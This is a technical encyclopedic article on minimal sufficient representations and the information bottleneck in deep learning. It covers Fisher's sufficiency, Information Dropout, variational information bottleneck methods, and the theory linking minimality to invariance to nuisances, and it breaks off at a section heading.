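# Minimal sufficient representations in deep learning

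## What sufficient and minimal mean

A minimal sufficient representation is a summary of data that keeps everything relevant to a given question and as little else as possible. The idea comes from statistics, where the data might be a thousand measurements and the summary their average. In deep learning, the data might be a photograph, the question which animal it shows, and the summary a list of numbers that a neural network computes on the way to its answer. *Information Dropout* (Achille and Soatto, 2016) defined a good learned representation in these terms and argued that injecting noise during training helps a network approximate one. *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations* (Achille and Soatto, 2017) proved that such a representation also ignores anything that affects the input but is irrelevant to the question, such as the lighting in the photograph.

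The data are x, and the task y is the quantity to be inferred from them. A representation z is any function of x, possibly a random one, that is used to infer y. Since z depends on y only through x, the three form a Markov chain, y → x → z, so y and z are independent given x.

### Quantities of information

Information theory, which Claude Shannon founded in the 1940s, puts numbers on keeping and losing. Entropy is the uncertainty about a variable before anyone observes it:

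H(x) = E[−log p(x)]

Here p(x) is the probability of an outcome and E denotes the average over outcomes. With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit. A fair coin flip has an entropy of 1 bit, a draw from eight equally likely outcomes has 3 bits, and a certainty has none. (Some papers use natural logarithms, which give nats; one nat is about 1.44 bits.) Conditional entropy is the uncertainty about x that remains, on average, after someone learns y:

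H(x|y) = H(x,y) − H(y)

Mutual information is the reduction in uncertainty that learning y brings:

I(x;y) = H(x) − H(x|y)

Mutual information is symmetric in x and y, and it equals zero exactly when they are independent. If y is a fair bit and x is a copy of y that is wrong 11 percent of the time, x carries about half a bit of information about y.

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence compares two probability distributions p and q for the same variable:

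KL(p‖q) = E_p[log p(x)/q(x)]

The KL divergence KL(p‖q) is an average over outcomes drawn from p. It is zero when p and q agree and positive otherwise. Mutual information is an average KL divergence, I(z;x) = E_x KL(p(z|x)‖p(z)). It measures how far, on average, knowing the input x shifts the distribution of z.

Processing x can never add information about y. This is the data processing inequality: in a chain y → x → z, I(z;y) ≤ I(x;y). Xie, in *Lecture 4*, a set of slides from a course on information theory, derives it by expanding one quantity in two ways:

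I(y;x,z) = I(y;z) + I(y;x|z) = I(y;x) + I(y;z|x)

The final term is zero because y and z are independent given x. So I(x;y) exceeds I(z;y) by I(y;x|z), the information about y that x adds once z is known. This quantity cannot be negative, which proves the inequality. When it is zero, z retains all the information x has about y.

### From sufficient to minimal sufficient

Statisticians called that case sufficiency long before Shannon. In *On the Mathematical Foundations of Theoretical Statistics*, Fisher (1922) wrote that the purpose of statistical methods is "the reduction of data", which means replacing many observations with a few quantities that retain, ideally, all of the relevant information. A statistic is any quantity calculated from the data, and Fisher called it sufficient when no other statistic from the same sample adds information about the unknown parameter. In probabilistic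 terms, given the value of a sufficient statistic, the distribution of any other statistic does not depend on the parameter.

Fisher arrived at the idea through a dispute over how to estimate the spread of a normal curve. Hand (2015), in *From evidence to understanding*, recounts that the astronomer Arthur Eddington recommended the average absolute deviation. Fisher showed that the average squared deviation contains all the information the sample holds about the spread, and that using absolute deviations requires 14 percent more observations to reach the same precision.

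Sufficiency depends on how the data arise. For normally distributed measurements with a known spread, the average is sufficient for the centre. Fisher also considered random lines drawn through a point at a fixed distance from a given line, and asked where their intersections with that line are centred. The average of a hundred intersections is no more accurate than a single one, but the median of a large sample works well. Sufficiency also depends on the question. Fisher noted that what counts as relevant changes when the investigator wants to know only the spread.

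A representation z of data x is sufficient for an unknown parameter y when I(z;y) = I(x;y). The complete data always satisfy this, so sufficiency alone doesn't require any reduction. In *Completeness, Similar Regions, and Unbiased Estimation*, Lehmann and Scheffé (1950) reasoned that since a sufficient statistic is meant to simplify a problem without losing anything of value, one should look for the sufficient statistic that simplifies it most. They called a sufficient statistic minimal if it is a function of every other sufficient statistic. Any statistic groups together the possible data sets that give it the same value, and a minimal one makes the coarsest grouping that is still sufficient.

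In the information form of the definition, a sufficient z is minimal when I(z;x) is the smallest possible among sufficient representations. A statistic that is minimal in the classical sense is a function of every other sufficient statistic z′, so the data processing inequality gives I(z;x) ≤ I(z′;x), and the statistic is also minimal in the information sense. Cvitkovic and Koliander (2019), in *Minimal Achievable Sufficient Statistic Learning*, point out that the converse holds for discrete variables but fails for continuous ones. When x is continuous, I(x;f(x)) is infinite for any continuous function f that is not constant, roughly because a real number has endlessly many digits and f passes on endlessly many of them, so minimizing the information cannot distinguish between such functions. To apply the information form to networks, researchers therefore either round the values into bins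 or add noise to z, and both choices affect the numbers they obtain.

### Ten flips of a coin

Suppose a coin has an unknown bias y, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely beforehand, and x is the sequence of ten flips. The 1,024 possible sequences have an entropy of about 8.45 bits, less than the maximum of 10, because early flips give some indication of the bias and hence of later flips.

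Let z be the number of heads. Under these assumptions every total from 0 to 10 is equally likely, so z has an entropy of log₂ 11, or 3.46 bits. As Xie shows, all sequences with the same number of heads are equally likely whatever the bias, so the order of the flips carries no information about y. Averaged over the possible totals, the order accounts for the other 4.99 bits, which z discards.

A statistic is sufficient if it carries as much information about the bias as the flips do. The ten flips have 8.45 bits of uncertainty, of which 7.21 remain on average once the bias is known, so they carry roughly 1.23 bits about the bias. The count of heads also carries 1.23 bits about it, so the count is sufficient. Counting heads in only the first nine flips gives 1.17 bits, so that statistic is not sufficient. The count together with the outcome of the first flip still carries 1.23 bits about the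 bias, but it carries 4.10 bits about x, compared with 3.46 for the count alone, so it is sufficient but not minimal.

The count of heads keeps 3.46 bits of information about the flips, although the flips contain only 1.23 bits about the bias. The difference comes from random variation, since a fair coin can land heads four times or six. Removing this variation from the count would also remove information about the bias, so a minimal sufficient representation may hold much more information than I(x;y).

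### Three independent bits

In a simpler case, the input completely determines the task. Let the input x = (y, n1, n2) consist of three independent fair bits, where y is the task. The bits n1 and n2 are nuisances, meaning that they affect the input but are independent of y.

| Representation z | I(z;x), bits | I(z;y), bits | Information about (n1, n2), bits | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x, the whole input | 3 | 1 | 2 | Sufficient, not minimal |
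| (y, n1) | 2 | 1 | 1 | Sufficient, not minimal |
| y | 1 | 1 | 0 | Sufficient and minimal |
| (n1, n2) | 2 | 0 | 2 | Not sufficient |

The amount of information a representation carries about the input doesn't indicate how relevant that information is to the task. The pairs (y, n1) and (n1, n2) each carry two bits about the input, but only the first is useful for predicting y, which it does perfectly.

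### The information bottleneck

Finding a minimal sufficient representation means choosing the conditional distribution p(z|x) that minimizes I(z;x) subject to H(y|z) = H(y|x). This constraint is equivalent to sufficiency because I(x;y) − I(z;y) = H(y|z) − H(y|x). Achille and Soatto call this problem difficult in general. Solving it requires the true joint distribution of x and y, which is unknown in practice, and a search over every random function of x.

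Exact sufficiency also requires that two inputs share a code only if they imply exactly the same probabilities for y. In the coin example, the 1,024 sequences fall into eleven groups, each of which can share a code. But each photograph may imply a slightly different probability of showing a cat, in which case an exact minimal summary would merge almost none of them. If instead every photograph determines the answer with certainty, the minimal summary is the answer itself, up to renaming, and finding it is as hard as the original task.

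Lehmann and Scheffé proved that a minimal sufficient statistic exists whenever the data are ordinary numerical vectors with a probability density. *To Compress or Not to Compress* (2023), a review of information theory in self-supervised learning, therefore overstates the difficulty in claiming that most distributions lack exact minimal sufficient statistics. For most families of distributions, though, the minimal sufficient statistic is not small. The number of components in a sufficient statistic generally grows with the number of observations, except in the exponential families, a special class that includes the coin and the normal curve.

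Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, replaced the exact requirement with a trade-off. They came to it from lossy compression. An engineer who compresses speech must first choose a distortion function, a rule for how much each kind of error matters, and that choice already decides which features of the sound survive. Tishby and colleagues proposed to let a second variable decide. For speech recognition it would be the transcript, which has far lower entropy than the sound wave, and for speaker identification the name of the speaker. The representation should then squeeze x as hard as possible while retaining information about y:

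minimize I(z;x) − β I(z;y)

Achille and Soatto write the information bottleneck (IB) objective differently:

minimize H(y|z) + β I(z;x)

Since H(y|z) = H(y) − I(z;y), and H(y) does not depend on z, both forms have the same solutions, but the β in one is the inverse of the β in the other. A β of 10 in the 1999 form corresponds to 0.1 in the later form, where a larger β discards more information. From here on, β refers to the later form.

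In that form, a bit of information about the input is worth keeping only if it brings at least β bits about the task. In the three-bit example, the objective is 3β for z = x, 2β for z = (y, n1) and β for z = y. For a constant z, which keeps nothing, it is 1, the full uncertainty about y. So the best choice is z = y for every β between 0 and 1, and a constant z for β above 1. Random representations cannot improve on this. By the data processing inequality, I(z;x) is at least I(z;y), so the objective is at least 1 − (1 − β) I(z;y), which is never below β when β is less than 1.

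In the coin example, five heads and six heads suggest similar biases, and merging them saves 0.18 bits about the flips while losing only about 0.01 bits about the bias. With β = 0.1, merging lowers the objective, although the result is no longer exactly sufficient. Sufficiency returns as β shrinks towards zero. At β = 0, the objective no longer penalizes larger representations, so keeping the whole input is as good as keeping the count. The equivalence with minimal sufficiency therefore holds in the limit of small β but not at zero itself.

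Tishby and colleagues also derived the form of the solution. An input x goes to code z with probability proportional to

p(z) exp(−KL(p(y|x)‖p(y|z)) / β)

An input thus tends to join a code that implies a similar distribution over y, and the smaller β is, the more similar the two distributions must be. Inputs that imply the same distribution over y are encoded the same way at every β, which is why the ten-flip sequences with equal counts are grouped together.

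The formula is circular, because p(z) and p(y|z) depend on the assignment of inputs to codes. The 1999 algorithm therefore assigns inputs to codes by the formula, recomputes p(z) and p(y|z) from that assignment, and repeats. Each step lowers the same objective or leaves it unchanged, so the procedure converges, although different starting points can lead to different solutions.

The algorithm applies when x and y take finitely many values and their joint distribution is available. These conditions held for problems such as clustering English words and classifying documents. But a 28-by-28-pixel black-and-white image has about 10²³⁶ possible values, too many to list in a table. In 2016, Achille and Soatto wrote that there was still no known algorithm that could minimize the objective for high-dimensional continuous variables, except Gaussian ones. Their method, Information Dropout, searches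 only among representations that a noisy network layer can produce.

### Networks and their training loss

A neural network is a chain of simple functions called layers. In *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning*, Buchanan, Pai and colleagues (2026) write the features entering one layer as zˡ and those entering the next as zˡ⁺¹ = fˡ(zˡ). A typical layer multiplies its input by a table of adjustable numbers, called weights, and passes each result through a fixed nonlinear function. The layer's outputs, called activations, are the usual candidates for z. In a classifier, the last layer produces one score per possible answer, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities q(y|x).

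Training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss. The standard loss for classification is cross-entropy, the average of −log q(y|x) over the training examples, where y is the correct answer. The loss on an example is 0.15 bits if the network gave the correct answer a probability of 0.9, and 6.6 bits if it gave 0.01. Stochastic gradient descent adjusts the weights by computing the loss on a small random batch of examples, finding which direction to change each weight to reduce that loss, moving all the weights slightly in those directions, and repeating with another batch.

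Averaged over the true distribution, cross-entropy equals H(y|z) plus the KL divergence between the true probabilities of y given z and the network's estimates of them. Reducing it therefore pushes towards sufficiency, and Achille and Soatto identify it with the first term of the IB objective. But the loss has no term corresponding to I(z;x). In the three-bit example, a network can reach zero cross-entropy whether z is x, (y, n1) or y alone. If ordinary training does favour y, the cause must therefore be the architecture, the noise or the optimizer.

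### The case for wanting minimality

Achille and Soatto give two reasons for preferring the smallest sufficient representation. It simplifies the task of the classifier that reads z, and it leaves fewer accidental patterns in the training examples for that classifier to overfit. In the three-bit example, a classifier that reads all of x must learn an answer for each of eight possible inputs, while one that reads only y has just two inputs to learn. Suppose the training set has four examples and n1 happens to match y in all of them, which has a 1 in 16 chance. The rule "answer n1" then fits the training set perfectly but is wrong half the time on new examples, and a classifier that reads only y cannot learn that rule.

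Both reasons are plausible, but neither follows from the definitions. Mutual information does not depend on how a representation arranges its contents. Relabeling the eleven possible head counts in random order leaves the representation exactly as minimal, but dividing the label by ten no longer estimates the bias, and the classifier needs a lookup table instead. Minimality also need not prevent overfitting, because the network learns the map from x to z from the same four examples as everything else. On those examples, z = n1 is as compact as z = y and predicts the answer just as well, so a preference for small representations does not favor y over n1.

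## Discarding information with learned noise, from 2016

Information Dropout (Achille and Soatto, November 2016) adds a penalty on I(z;x) to the cross-entropy loss. It multiplies a layer's activations by random noise. The network learns how much noise to apply for each input, and the penalty grows as the noise decreases.

### A penalty for every example

Because I(z;x) is an average of KL divergences over inputs, each training example can contribute its own share. The IB objective then becomes a loss that stochastic gradient descent can minimize:

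L = (1/N) Σᵢ { E_z[−log q(yᵢ|z)] + β KL(p(z|xᵢ)‖p(z)) }

Here N is the number of training examples, and E_z averages over the noise in z. The first term is cross-entropy, and the KL term is the example's contribution to I(z;x).

For continuous activations the KL term is infinite unless the layer adds noise. It also requires p(z), which is out of reach because computing it means averaging over every possible input. Achille and Soatto replace p(z) with a simple formula r(z), called a prior. For any genuine probability distribution r,

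E_x KL(p(z|x)‖r(z)) = I(z;x) + KL(p(z)‖r(z))

The last term cannot be negative, so the substitute is an upper bound on I(z;x), and a network that keeps the substitute low must also keep I(z;x) low. The bound gets tighter as r gets closer to the real distribution of codes.

### Noise that depends on the input

An Information Dropout layer first computes its activations f(x) in the usual way. A second set of weights computes a noise level α(x) for each activation from the same input. The layer then outputs

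z = ε · f(x), with log ε drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation α(x)

This is called log-normal noise. At α = 0.7, about two-thirds of the draws multiply the activation by something between 0.50 and 2.01, which obscures all but large differences in the activation. At α = 0.175, the range is 0.84 to 1.19, so later layers can recover the activation fairly precisely.

To train α, the layer draws a standard normal number e and computes ε = exp(α e). For a fixed e, z is a smooth function of α, so gradient descent can adjust the weights that produce α along with all the other weights. This is called the reparameterization trick. One draw per example is enough in practice.

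The penalty depends on the type of unit. A rectified linear unit (ReLU) outputs its input when that is positive and zero otherwise. For these units Achille and Soatto chose a prior that is flat on a logarithmic scale, r(log z) = c, which gives the same weight to the range from 1 to 2 as to the range from 100 to 200. The derivation takes three steps when f(x) is positive:

1. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, log z = log f(x) + log ε. Rewriting both distributions in terms of log z does not change the KL divergence between them.
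2. Given x, log z is normal with mean log f(x) and standard deviation α(x). Because the prior has the same density everywhere, the position of this bell curve makes no difference, and f(x) drops out.
3. What remains is minus the entropy of the bell curve, minus log c. A normal curve has entropy log α + ½ log(2πe), so KL = −log α(x) + constant.

When f(x) is zero, z is zero whatever the noise. The prior therefore includes a lump of probability q at zero, and the cost in that case is −log q. Leaving this case aside, the loss for one example is

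cross-entropy − β Σ log α(x) + constant

with the sum running over the units of the layer. The arXiv version of the paper prints this combined loss with signs that conflict with the formulas behind it. The code that Achille and Soatto published computes the loss as given here, and a re-derivation in *Information Plane Analysis for Dropout Neural Networks* (2023) agrees with it.

Halving α adds log 2 to the penalty, which is exactly one bit per unit:

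| Noise level α | Middle two-thirds of noise factors | Penalty relative to α = 0.7, bits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.50 to 2.01 | 0 |
| 0.35 | 0.70 to 1.42 | 1 |
| 0.175 | 0.84 to 1.19 | 2 |
| 0.0875 | 0.92 to 1.09 | 3 |

*Variational Dropout and the Local Reparameterization Trick* (Kingma, Salimans and Welling, 2015) had used the same prior for weights and compared it to floating-point format, in which computers store a real number as a scale and a limited number of significant digits. A penalty of this kind limits the digits. Each halving of α adds one significant binary digit to the activation. In a layer of 1,000 units, halving α for every unit adds 1,000 bits, which is worth doing only if cross-entropy falls by more than β times that amount.

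The formula sets no upper limit on α. For a unit that contributes nothing to the task, the loss keeps falling as α rises. Achille and Soatto report that too much noise leads training to poor solutions, so they cap α at 0.7 (0.5 in the first version of the paper). At 0.7 the variance of the noise is about 1.03, close to the variance of 1 in ordinary dropout, which switches off units at random, at its usual rate of one-half. The sample layer in the code's documentation multiplies by 0.7 twice, apparently by mistake, so anyone who copies it gets a cap of about 0.49.

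Softplus units are a smooth approximation of ReLU units whose output is always positive. Their activations roughly follow a log-normal distribution, so Achille and Soatto use one as the prior, with mean μ and standard deviation σ on the log scale. The penalty is then the divergence between two normal curves:

KL = [α² + (log f(x) − μ)²] / 2σ² − log(α/σ) − ½

The paper prints μ² instead of (log f(x) − μ)². The substitution is correct only when f(x) = 1. Unlike the ReLU penalty, this one also pulls the activations towards the centre of the prior. It stays finite without a cap because the α² term eventually outweighs the logarithm.

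### A prior that does not add up to one

In a ReLU network, doubling a layer's activations and halving the next layer's weights leaves every output unchanged, so the penalty should not depend on scale. The flat, or log-uniform, prior r(z) = c/z is the only one that gives a penalty independent of scale. But it gives equal weight to every doubling of z, and there are infinitely many doublings, so the prior is improper, meaning that no value of c makes the total probability equal to one. In a later paper, Achille and Soatto note that this leaves the constant in the penalty arbitrary.

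Restricting the log-uniform prior to a finite range makes it a proper distribution, but the penalty then depends on the range. If all activations lie between 0.01 and 100 and the prior covers only that range, a unit with α = 0.7 has a penalty of about 1.7 bits, ignoring edge effects. If the range is 0.0001 to 10,000 instead, the penalty is 2.7 bits. The published code sets the same unit's penalty to zero. In all three cases, reducing α from 0.7 to 0.35 adds one bit. Only differences in the penalty are therefore meaningful, and its total does not measure how many bits a layer holds about an image. Even the differences match changes in I(z;x) only to the extent that the real distribution of activations stays equally close to the prior.

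In *Variational Bayesian dropout*, Hron, Matthews and Ghahramani (2018) found a more serious problem with applying the same prior to weights. Kingma and colleagues had presented their method as approximate Bayesian inference. Bayesian inference multiplies a prior by the probability of the observed data to get a posterior, an updated distribution over weights. The log-uniform prior puts infinite mass near zero. A network with one weight at zero usually still gives the observed data some probability, so the product also has infinite mass, and the posterior that the method is supposed to approximate does not exist.

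The Bayesian interpretation still fails if the range is cut off. For a logistic regression with a single observation, Hron and colleagues showed that as the range widens, the posterior mean can tend to zero, any positive number or infinity, depending on how the two ends of the range move. The training objective is still well behaved, because its penalty rises steadily with the ratio of a weight's squared mean to its variance. They concluded that the method works as ordinary fitting with a penalty, so users can weight the penalty as they like.

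The main objection does not apply to Information Dropout, because it puts the prior on activations and does not claim to have a posterior over weights. Its penalty also had a free coefficient β from the start. But with ReLU units the prior does not integrate to one, so the penalty is not guaranteed to be an upper bound on I(z;x), and a low penalty is not by itself evidence that a representation is close to minimal. The Softplus version has a proper prior and keeps the bound.

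### Dropout and autoencoders as special cases

Dropout was a standard defence against overfitting by 2016. The original binary version sets each activation to zero with probability p and divides the rest by 1 − p to keep the average the same. This is equivalent to an Information Dropout layer in which the noise ε is either 0 or 1/(1 − p) and p does not depend on the input. The equivalence does not extend to the full loss, because the KL divergence between a distribution on isolated values and a smooth prior is infinite. The KL penalty therefore has to be omitted, but it would have nothing to adjust anyway when p is fixed.

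Kingma and colleagues point out that Gaussian noise with mean 1 and variance p/(1 − p) works at least as well as binary noise. Their method, variational dropout, learns the variance. They derived it from uncertainty about the weights, and showed how to convert that uncertainty into noise on activations. Information Dropout derives a very similar loss from the information bottleneck, but its noise level can change with each input and β can take any value. Achille and Soatto observe that Kingma and colleagues had already found it helpful to rescale the penalty, although the Bayesian derivation of variational dropout does not permit this.

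The variational autoencoder, which Diederik Kingma and Max Welling introduced in 2013, is a network that encodes an input into a noisy code and then reconstructs the input from it. In Information Dropout's terms its task is the input itself. Putting y = x and β = 1 into the loss gives

E_z[−log q(x|z)] + KL(p(z|x)‖r(z))

which is the autoencoder's loss exactly. Achille and Soatto conclude that the autoencoder's code can be thought of as a minimal sufficient representation for reconstruction. That reading is too generous. When y = x, the exact IB objective at β = 1 is H(x|z) + I(z;x), which equals H(x) for every z, so the objective has no preference between keeping everything and keeping nothing. Any preference that the autoencoder does show must come from the limits of its decoder and the mismatch between prior and codes. What the derivation does establish is that one loss function covers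 both methods.

They also tested the equivalence by building an autoencoder twice, once with the usual Gaussian code and once with an Information Dropout layer. The scores are a lower bound on the log-probability that the model gives to test data, so values closer to zero are better:

| Size of code | Hidden units in encoder and in decoder | Gaussian code | Information Dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
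| 256 | 512 | −98.75 | −100.04 |
| 512 | 1,024 | −99.03 | −99.07 |
| 768 | 1,536 | −98.72 | −99.10 |

The Gaussian code is slightly ahead at every size, by at most 1.3, which fits the claim that the two perform similarly.

### Why the penalty also favours independent components

The priors above treat each component of z separately, so that r(z) is a product r₁(z₁) r₂(z₂) and so on. Achille and Soatto chose this for convenience, but it has a side effect. With such a factorized prior, the average penalty splits into

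I(z;x) + TC(z) + Σⱼ KL(p(zⱼ)‖rⱼ(zⱼ))

TC(z) is the total correlation, KL(p(z)‖Πⱼ p(zⱼ)), which measures how far the components of z are from being independent. If training also adjusts the prior, the best choice for each rⱼ is p(zⱼ), and the last term is zero. Minimizing the loss is then the same as minimizing cross-entropy plus β(I(z;x) + TC(z)).

Suppose that z consists of two copies of the same fair bit. It carries one bit about the input, but a factorized prior assigns equal probability to all four possible pairs, so the penalty is two bits. Dropping the duplicate reduces the penalty by one bit without losing any information about the input. Achille and Soatto call a representation with zero total correlation disentangled. This means that its components are statistically independent, but does not imply that each corresponds to something a person would recognize, such as colour or position.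 The penalties on information and total correlation cannot be tuned separately, because β multiplies both.

The first version of the paper developed the same idea differently, using an example in which a rotation mixes two independent Gaussian variables before they reach the network. One of the variables is the task. The network can apply any rotation to its input, and without added noise, every rotation gives the same cross-entropy. When the network can also add independent noise to each output and there is a small penalty on information, the best solution undoes the mixing, then adds unlimited noise to the irrelevant variable and very little to the task. The paper conjectured that something similar holds for more general representations.

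### The Gaussian version

In December 2016, a group at Google published nearly the same loss. *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck* (Alemi, Fischer and colleagues, 2016) describes Achille and Soatto's work as concurrent and the most closely related. In this method, usually called VIB, the encoder outputs a mean m(x) and a spread s(x) for each component, and z is drawn from the corresponding Gaussian. "Variational" means that tractable distributions replace intractable ones. A decoder network q(y|z) replaces the true p(y|z), and a prior r(z) replaces p(z). With q, cross-entropy is an upper bound on H(y|z), and with a proper r, the KL term is an upper bound on I(z;x). The VIB loss is therefore an upper bound on the whole IB objective.

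| | Information Dropout | VIB |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Multiplicative, log-normal | Additive, Gaussian |
| Prior | Log-uniform (ReLU) or log-normal (Softplus) | Standard normal |
| Penalty per component | −log α + constant (ReLU) | ½(m² + s² − 1) − log s |
| Upper bound on I(z;x) | Only with the log-normal prior | Yes |

Multiplying by log-normal noise is the same as adding Gaussian noise to the logarithm, so Information Dropout with Softplus units is a VIB on log z. The choice of prior matters more than the type of noise, because an upper bound on the number of bits in a representation requires a proper prior.

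Alemi and colleagues first trained networks on MNIST, a collection of 70,000 small images of handwritten digits. With β = 0.001, their network misclassified 1.13 percent of test images, compared with 1.38 percent for a plain network and 1.34 percent for one with dropout. The best results came when the bound on I(z;x) was between 10 and 100 bits. The error rate rose sharply once β passed about 0.01, where the representation held fewer than the 3.3 bits needed to tell ten digits apart.

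For ImageNet, a set of about a million photographs in 1,000 classes, they trained a small VIB network on the 1,536 features that an existing network computes just before its answer. At β = 0.01, it classified 80.12 percent of validation images correctly while keeping at most about 45 bits per image. With β = 0, which removes the penalty on information, that upper bound rose to more than 10,000 bits and accuracy fell to 78.87 percent. The original network was slightly more accurate than any of the compressed ones, at 80.4 percent. The 45-bit representation may not be minimal, because a label among 1,000 classes needs at most 10 bits, and a minimal representation would need no more than that if the image determines the label.

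The group also tried adversarial attacks, which make small changes to an image to change a network's answer. The attacks made the uncompressed networks label all 30 test photographs "soccer ball", but the VIB network gave that label to only 17. The attacks still made it mislabel the other 13 as something else.

### Experiments with Information Dropout

Achille and Soatto first mapped which parts of an image a network keeps information about. They trained a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters at every position, to name the digit in Cluttered MNIST images. Each image measures 96 by 96 pixels and contains one digit among 21 distracting objects. They used 60,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. For several test images, they mapped the KL penalty at each position in the first three dropout layers. At small β, the penalty was high at both the digit and the distractors.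 At larger β, the penalty at the distractors shrank from one layer to the next, as soon as a layer's units covered a large enough patch of the image to tell a distractor from a digit. In the later layers, the map alone was enough to locate the digit.

The maps are good evidence that α(x) adapts to the content of each image, which fixed-rate noise cannot do. They are weaker evidence about information, because they show the training penalty itself, whose zero point is arbitrary, for only a handful of images.

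A second experiment tests directly whether the network discards information. The authors pasted MNIST digits over photographs from CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small colour images in ten classes, and trained a network to classify the photograph, so the digit was a nuisance. They then trained a second network to identify the digit from the first network's representation. As β increased, the second network made more errors on the digits, while the first made fewer on the photographs. This matches the prediction, even though the first network was never told what to ignore. The second network's errors do not prove that the digit is gone, however, because a better classifier might still recover it.

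The comparison with binary dropout used fully connected networks with three hidden layers on MNIST and convolutional networks with varying numbers of filters on CIFAR-10, both in a range of sizes. Information Dropout had lower error at every size, with the largest advantage in small networks. The authors suggest that binary dropout wastes capacity that small networks need, while learned noise preserves the useful units. In support of this explanation, Information Dropout also had lower error on MNIST, averaged over three runs, than log-normal noise with the same variance but a constant level. But variational dropout, whose noise does not depend on the input, did about as well once its penalty had a suitable weight. Accuracy thus seems to depend on learning the noise level, but perhaps not on adapting it to each input.

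To study total correlation, Achille and Soatto trained a CIFAR-10 network with Softplus units and a quarter of the usual filters. Raising β lowered both the total correlation of the final layer and the test error, until β became so large that the network passed on too little information about the class and the error rose sharply. Because β changes I(z;x) and total correlation at once, the experiment doesn't show which of them reduced the error.

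The experiments put only slight pressure on the network towards minimality, which limits what the results show about it. The authors divide the penalty by the number of training examples, so the β in the experiments differs from the β in the IB objective. Their published code suggests β = 3 for CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images, so the equivalent value in the objective is 0.00006. At that value, discarding 1,000 nats of information about an image improves the objective only if cross-entropy rises by less than 0.06 nats.

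The code can also switch off the noise when running the trained network. The classifier then receives f(x) directly, and the penalty no longer limits how much information reaches it. A network may therefore be close to minimal with the noise on but retain far more information with it off. Alemi and colleagues tried both settings in their adversarial tests and saw no noticeable difference, so at least some of the benefit comes from the weights learned by training with noise.

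### Later uses

A few researchers adopted the log-normal noise. *Deep Learning under Privileged Information Using Heteroscedastic Dropout* (2018) computes the noise level from extra information that is available only during training. *An Achievable and Analytic Solution to Information Bottleneck for Gaussian Mixtures* (2023) uses Information Dropout as its benchmark for solving bottleneck problems numerically. *BMRS* (2024) is a method for removing unnecessary parts of a network. Like earlier work on pruning, it truncates both the noise and the log-uniform prior at finite limits, which makes the prior proper but requires choosing the limits.

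The Gaussian version spread more widely, and some of the work on it addressed its weaknesses. Its fixed standard normal prior may fit the real codes badly, and its penalty on I(z;x) also penalizes information about the task. Ian Fischer, who co-wrote the VIB paper, proposed penalizing I(z;x|y) instead, which is the information about the input that remains once the label is known. If a representation holds 45 bits about the image, 10 of them about the label, this quantity is 35 bits. *Unpacking Information Bottlenecks* (2020), a comparison of such objectives, notes that Fischer's results compare favourably with VIB's and suggests that his more flexible prior may be the reason.

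In 2026 researchers used the VIB penalty well outside image classification. *IronMan* (2026), a system for robot manipulation, compresses video features into a small set of tokens and uses them to predict the robot's next actions. It also trains the video network to model the scene in detail, so compression applies only to what reaches the action predictor. *Information Filtering via Variational Regularization for Robot Manipulation* (2026) filters information later, inside the network that decodes actions, and leaves the robot's view of the scene unchanged. In physics, *Information bottleneck for learning the phase space of dynamics from high-dimensional observations* (2026) compresses two sets of observations at once and keeps what their codes have in common. *Don't Handcraft, Learn* (2026) uses the penalty to decide which points of a simulation mesh need finer resolution. The paper describes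 minimizing its loss as equivalent to optimizing the bottleneck objective, but the derivation only gives a bound.

Some authors use the theory to interpret an existing loss. *JEDI* (2026) trains a model to predict one observation's representation from another's. It shows that this prediction loss is part of a variational bottleneck objective, but states that recovering the full objective would require optimizing a further regularizing term.

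*Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest recent test of whether the penalty improves accuracy. The researchers used networks that first predict concepts named by people, such as the colour of a wing, and then derive the answer from those concepts. They trained seven such models without the penalty and with each of two forms of it. On a set of bird photographs, accuracy rose in all 14 comparisons, for example from 70.8 to 72.7 percent. On a smaller set of everyday objects, one model improved from 79.7 to 86.0 percent. On a set of animal photographs, accuracy rose in six comparisons, fell in seven and stayed level in one. The abstract describes the gains as consistent, which is accurate for the bird photographs but not for the animal photographs.

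## The proof that a minimal sufficient representation ignores nuisances, 2017 to 2018

When Achille and Soatto raised the penalty in Information Dropout, their photograph classifier lost information about the digits pasted over its inputs. They gave a general reason in *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations*, released in 2017 and published in a journal in 2018. A sufficient representation z needs I(x;y) bits for the task, so its information about any nuisance cannot exceed I(z;x) − I(x;y). Reducing I(z;x) while keeping z sufficient lowers this limit for every nuisance, including those nobody has listed.

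### Why occlusion required a different definition

Earlier work on vision mostly treated nuisances as groups. A group is a set of transformations, such as rotations, in which any two combine into another member and each has an inverse. An image's orbit is the set of all images that the group's transformations can turn it into. *Probabilistic symmetries and invariant neural networks* (2019) defines a maximal invariant as a function that is constant on each orbit and takes different values on different orbits. For rotations, a maximal invariant discards only the angle.

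*Steps Towards a Theory of Visual Information* (2011) lists occlusion, quantization and noise among the nuisances that have no inverse, and notes that constructions based on groups fail when they are present. In an extreme case, a hand over the lens turns every photograph into the same black image. A function that keeps its value under every occlusion must therefore give every photograph the same value, which makes it useless.

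The 2011 manuscript also expressed doubt that a classifier could learn to discard nuisances from raw images. The variety left after factoring out viewpoint and contrast is infinitesimal compared with the variety of raw images, so the classifier would devote nearly all its resources to nuisances.

Soatto and Chiuso (2014), in *Visual Representations*, replaced maximal invariance with sufficient invariance. Their ideal representation is a minimal sufficient statistic for a stated task that is also invariant to nuisances. It may discard information that a maximal invariant keeps, provided the task doesn't need that information. For example, averaging an image over all rotations about its centre leaves only concentric circles, which aren't enough to reconstruct the image but may be enough to classify it. What counts as a nuisance also depends on the task, so viewpoint is a nuisance for recognizing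 an object but not for navigating around it.

To build such a representation, they score each possible answer by how probable the image would be under the most favourable nuisance. The list of scores is invariant and sufficient, but exact scores are rarely practical to compute. With occlusion, finding the most favourable nuisance means searching every subset of pixels that might be visible, about 10³⁰ of them for a 10-by-10 patch. Soatto, Dong and Karianakis (2014), in *Visual Scene Representations*, used this difficulty to justify the local patches common in computer vision, which fix the shape of the visible region and leave only its size to search over.

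In this approach, the designer still had to model the nuisances. The 2017 paper removed that requirement by deriving invariance from the other two properties.

### Four properties and a decomposition

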